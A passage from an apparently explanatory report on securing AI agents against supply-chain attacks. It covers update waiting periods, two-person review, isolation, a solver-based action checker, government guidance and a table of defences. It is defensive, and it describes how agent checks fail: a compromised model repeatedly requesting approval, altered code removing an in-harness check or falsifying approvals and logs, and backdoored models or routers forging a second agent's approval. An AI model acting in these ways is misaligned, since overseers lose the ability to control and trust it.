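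### How many projects wait

Few projects used waiting periods while they were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted a wait, most commonly seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security reasons, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool, which suggests that such warnings matter more than general advice.

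On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who installs a package by hand will still get the newest release unless the package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, has its own wait.

Package managers have added this feature quickly. Willison (2026) lists pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own program, as having it from September 2025. The Python installer pip at first accepted only fixed dates. According to Willison, it accepted relative periods, such as "seven days", from April 2026, the month after the LiteLLM attack. By September, npm's program and several others also had the feature.

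A setting can also fail silently. Tanaka and colleagues found one project whose configuration used a name that Dependabot did not recognise, so the setting delayed nothing. Nesbitt recounts that an old version of pnpm ignored the setting during a compromise that affected Nx. The newest versions of npm and pnpm report an error for settings they don't recognise.

### Two-person approval

A rule that two people must approve every change is most useful against one stolen account or one employee acting alone. It should cover system prompts, skills and release scripts as well as program code, because each can change what the agent does. The repository also has to enforce the rule, or someone can bypass it, as happened at xAI in May 2025.

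Even an enforced review rule fails if reviewers miss the problem, as xAI's reviewers did with the February edit to Grok's prompt. In the XZ attack, a second reviewer of the public repository could not have seen the code that activated the backdoor, because it was only in the release archives. Someone therefore also has to check that the released package matches the reviewed source.

### Narrow permissions and isolated execution

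Confinement still works when every earlier defence has failed, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the tampering. The simplest form is giving the agent fewer permissions. Paulsen recommends running builds in environments that are deleted after each job, making credentials expire within an hour and blocking outbound connections to unlisted addresses. A compromised package could then steal little and would have nowhere to send it.

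The list of permitted addresses would have worked well against the agent-framework malware, which sent everything it collected to a single outside web address. It would have done much less against the Nx malware, which posted stolen data on GitHub, because most developers have to permit connections to GitHub. To stop that, a company would have to restrict what its machines can do on GitHub.

Restrictions on installation scripts have a similar gap. Trent (2026) explains in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that since version 12, released on 8 July 2026, npm has skipped these scripts unless the user approves them. The tampered Nx and Cline releases relied on such a script, but the agent-framework malware instead used a file that Python processes at start-up.

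Confinement can also apply to single actions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker placed between the model and the outside world. The checker translates each proposed action into logical statements, and a program called a solver tests them against fixed rules. When the system is in state *s*, the checker permits action *a* only if the resulting state, *δ(s, a)*, satisfies every rule.

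Because the state includes earlier actions, an attacker can't get around a limit by dividing a large payment into small ones. Suppose a rule limits the small firm's payment assistant to a total of 1,000 euros a day. After six payments of 150 euros, the checker would refuse a seventh of the same size because it would bring the total to 1,050.

Wu and colleagues assume the model is a hostile expert that knows all the rules. In their tests, no attack succeeded, the checker blocked no legitimate actions, and the core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds in the payment test. But they tested only two scenarios, payments and data theft, and the guarantee covers only harms that somebody has written a rule against.

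Microsoft recommends that ordinary code decide when to ask for human approval, so that the model can't skip the request. Approval requests should split a combined action into its parts, and actions that are hard to reverse should need stronger approval. A monitor should also raise an alarm when an agent requests approval unusually often, because a compromised model can keep asking until somebody approves.

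### Keeping a check out of the attacker's reach

Every check depends on some set of components *D*. If *A* is the set of components the attacker can alter, the check can be relied on only when the two sets have nothing in common:

*A ∩ D = ∅*

Wu and colleagues assume this condition holds: the attacker in their study can't alter the solver or the rules, or bypass the checker. In a real agent, whether it holds depends on where the checker runs and who supplies it. For example, a list of permitted addresses protects against altered code if it is in the company's firewall, but not if it is in the agent's settings.

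Altered code in the payment assistant could also falsify approvals and logs, but it could not change the bank's own statement or the amount the bank's app shows on the owner's phone before a transfer. Six government cyber agencies therefore advise, in guidance from May 2026, keeping agents in isolated areas "with no write access to logs".

The same guidance suggests using a second agent to check the first one's tasks. That helps only if the two agents don't share a backdoored model or a router that can forge the second agent's approval.

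Adding a security tool also adds a supplier that could be compromised, as Trivy's role in the LiteLLM attack shows. The tool should therefore run with as few permissions as any other component, and in a separate job from the one that publishes releases.

### Official guidance and law

The guidance just mentioned is Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its other authors are the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. On supply chains, it recommends that organisations:

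- keep a register of trusted third-party components and consult an SBOM when they buy an agent;
- permit only listed tools and versions, and regularly check that these are secure;
- use tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language;
- require agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code;
- let designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

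The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many coding agents already run on machines that hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials, which goes against that advice. The agencies give no figures for how well their measures work, and they acknowledge that compromised third-party components can be very hard to detect.

The Australian Signals Directorate's companion document, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), covers the AI supply chain more broadly, including training data, models, software and hardware. The additions in its March revision, which the UK's cyber security centre and the NSA also endorsed, include quarantining and testing data before internal use, and testing whether models perform as expected, though performance tests rarely expose a backdoor.

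The May document refers organisations to the Secure Software Development Framework, a voluntary set of practices that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for software producers. A July 2024 NIST supplement extends the framework to AI models and recommends checking the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to take due care when they use third-party components in products sold in the EU, and to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, so the company that sells the finished product is responsible for many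 of the packages inside an agent. The Act defines an SBOM in terms of the components of a product's software, so it is unclear whether prompts and model weights belong in it.

### Defences by type of compromise

In the table, "outside check" means a limit or monitor that the altered component's supplier can't change, such as the bank's daily limit.

| Defence | Altered code | Altered system prompt | Altered weights | Malicious router |
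|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Detects changes made after signing | Same, if the signature covers the prompt | Detects changes made after signing, but not poisoned training | Detects changed answers only if the provider signs them |
| Build provenance | Exposes releases made outside the normal build | Same, for prompts inside a package | Can expose an altered conversion, if others can repeat it | No effect |
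| Short-lived publishing credentials | Remove the permanent token an attacker could steal | Same, for prompts inside a package | Same, where the model registry supports them | No effect |
| Inventory with fingerprints | Identifies affected machines | Reveals a changed prompt | Reveals a changed file | Shows which agents use the router |
| Pinned version | Blocks later tampered releases | Blocks later edits | Blocks later uploads, but not changes to a hosted model | No effect |
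| Seven-day wait | Stops releases that are withdrawn within a week | Same, for prompts inside a package | Little effect | No effect |
| Two-person approval | Can stop a single insider or stolen account | Same | Same, at the developer | No effect |
| Tool-call check in the harness | No protection, because the attacker can remove it | Blocks forbidden actions | Blocks forbidden actions | Blocks forbidden actions, but not reading of traffic |
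| Narrow permissions and outside checks | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit harmful actions, but not reading of traffic |
| Attested router or direct connection | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents the router's operator from reading or changing traffic |
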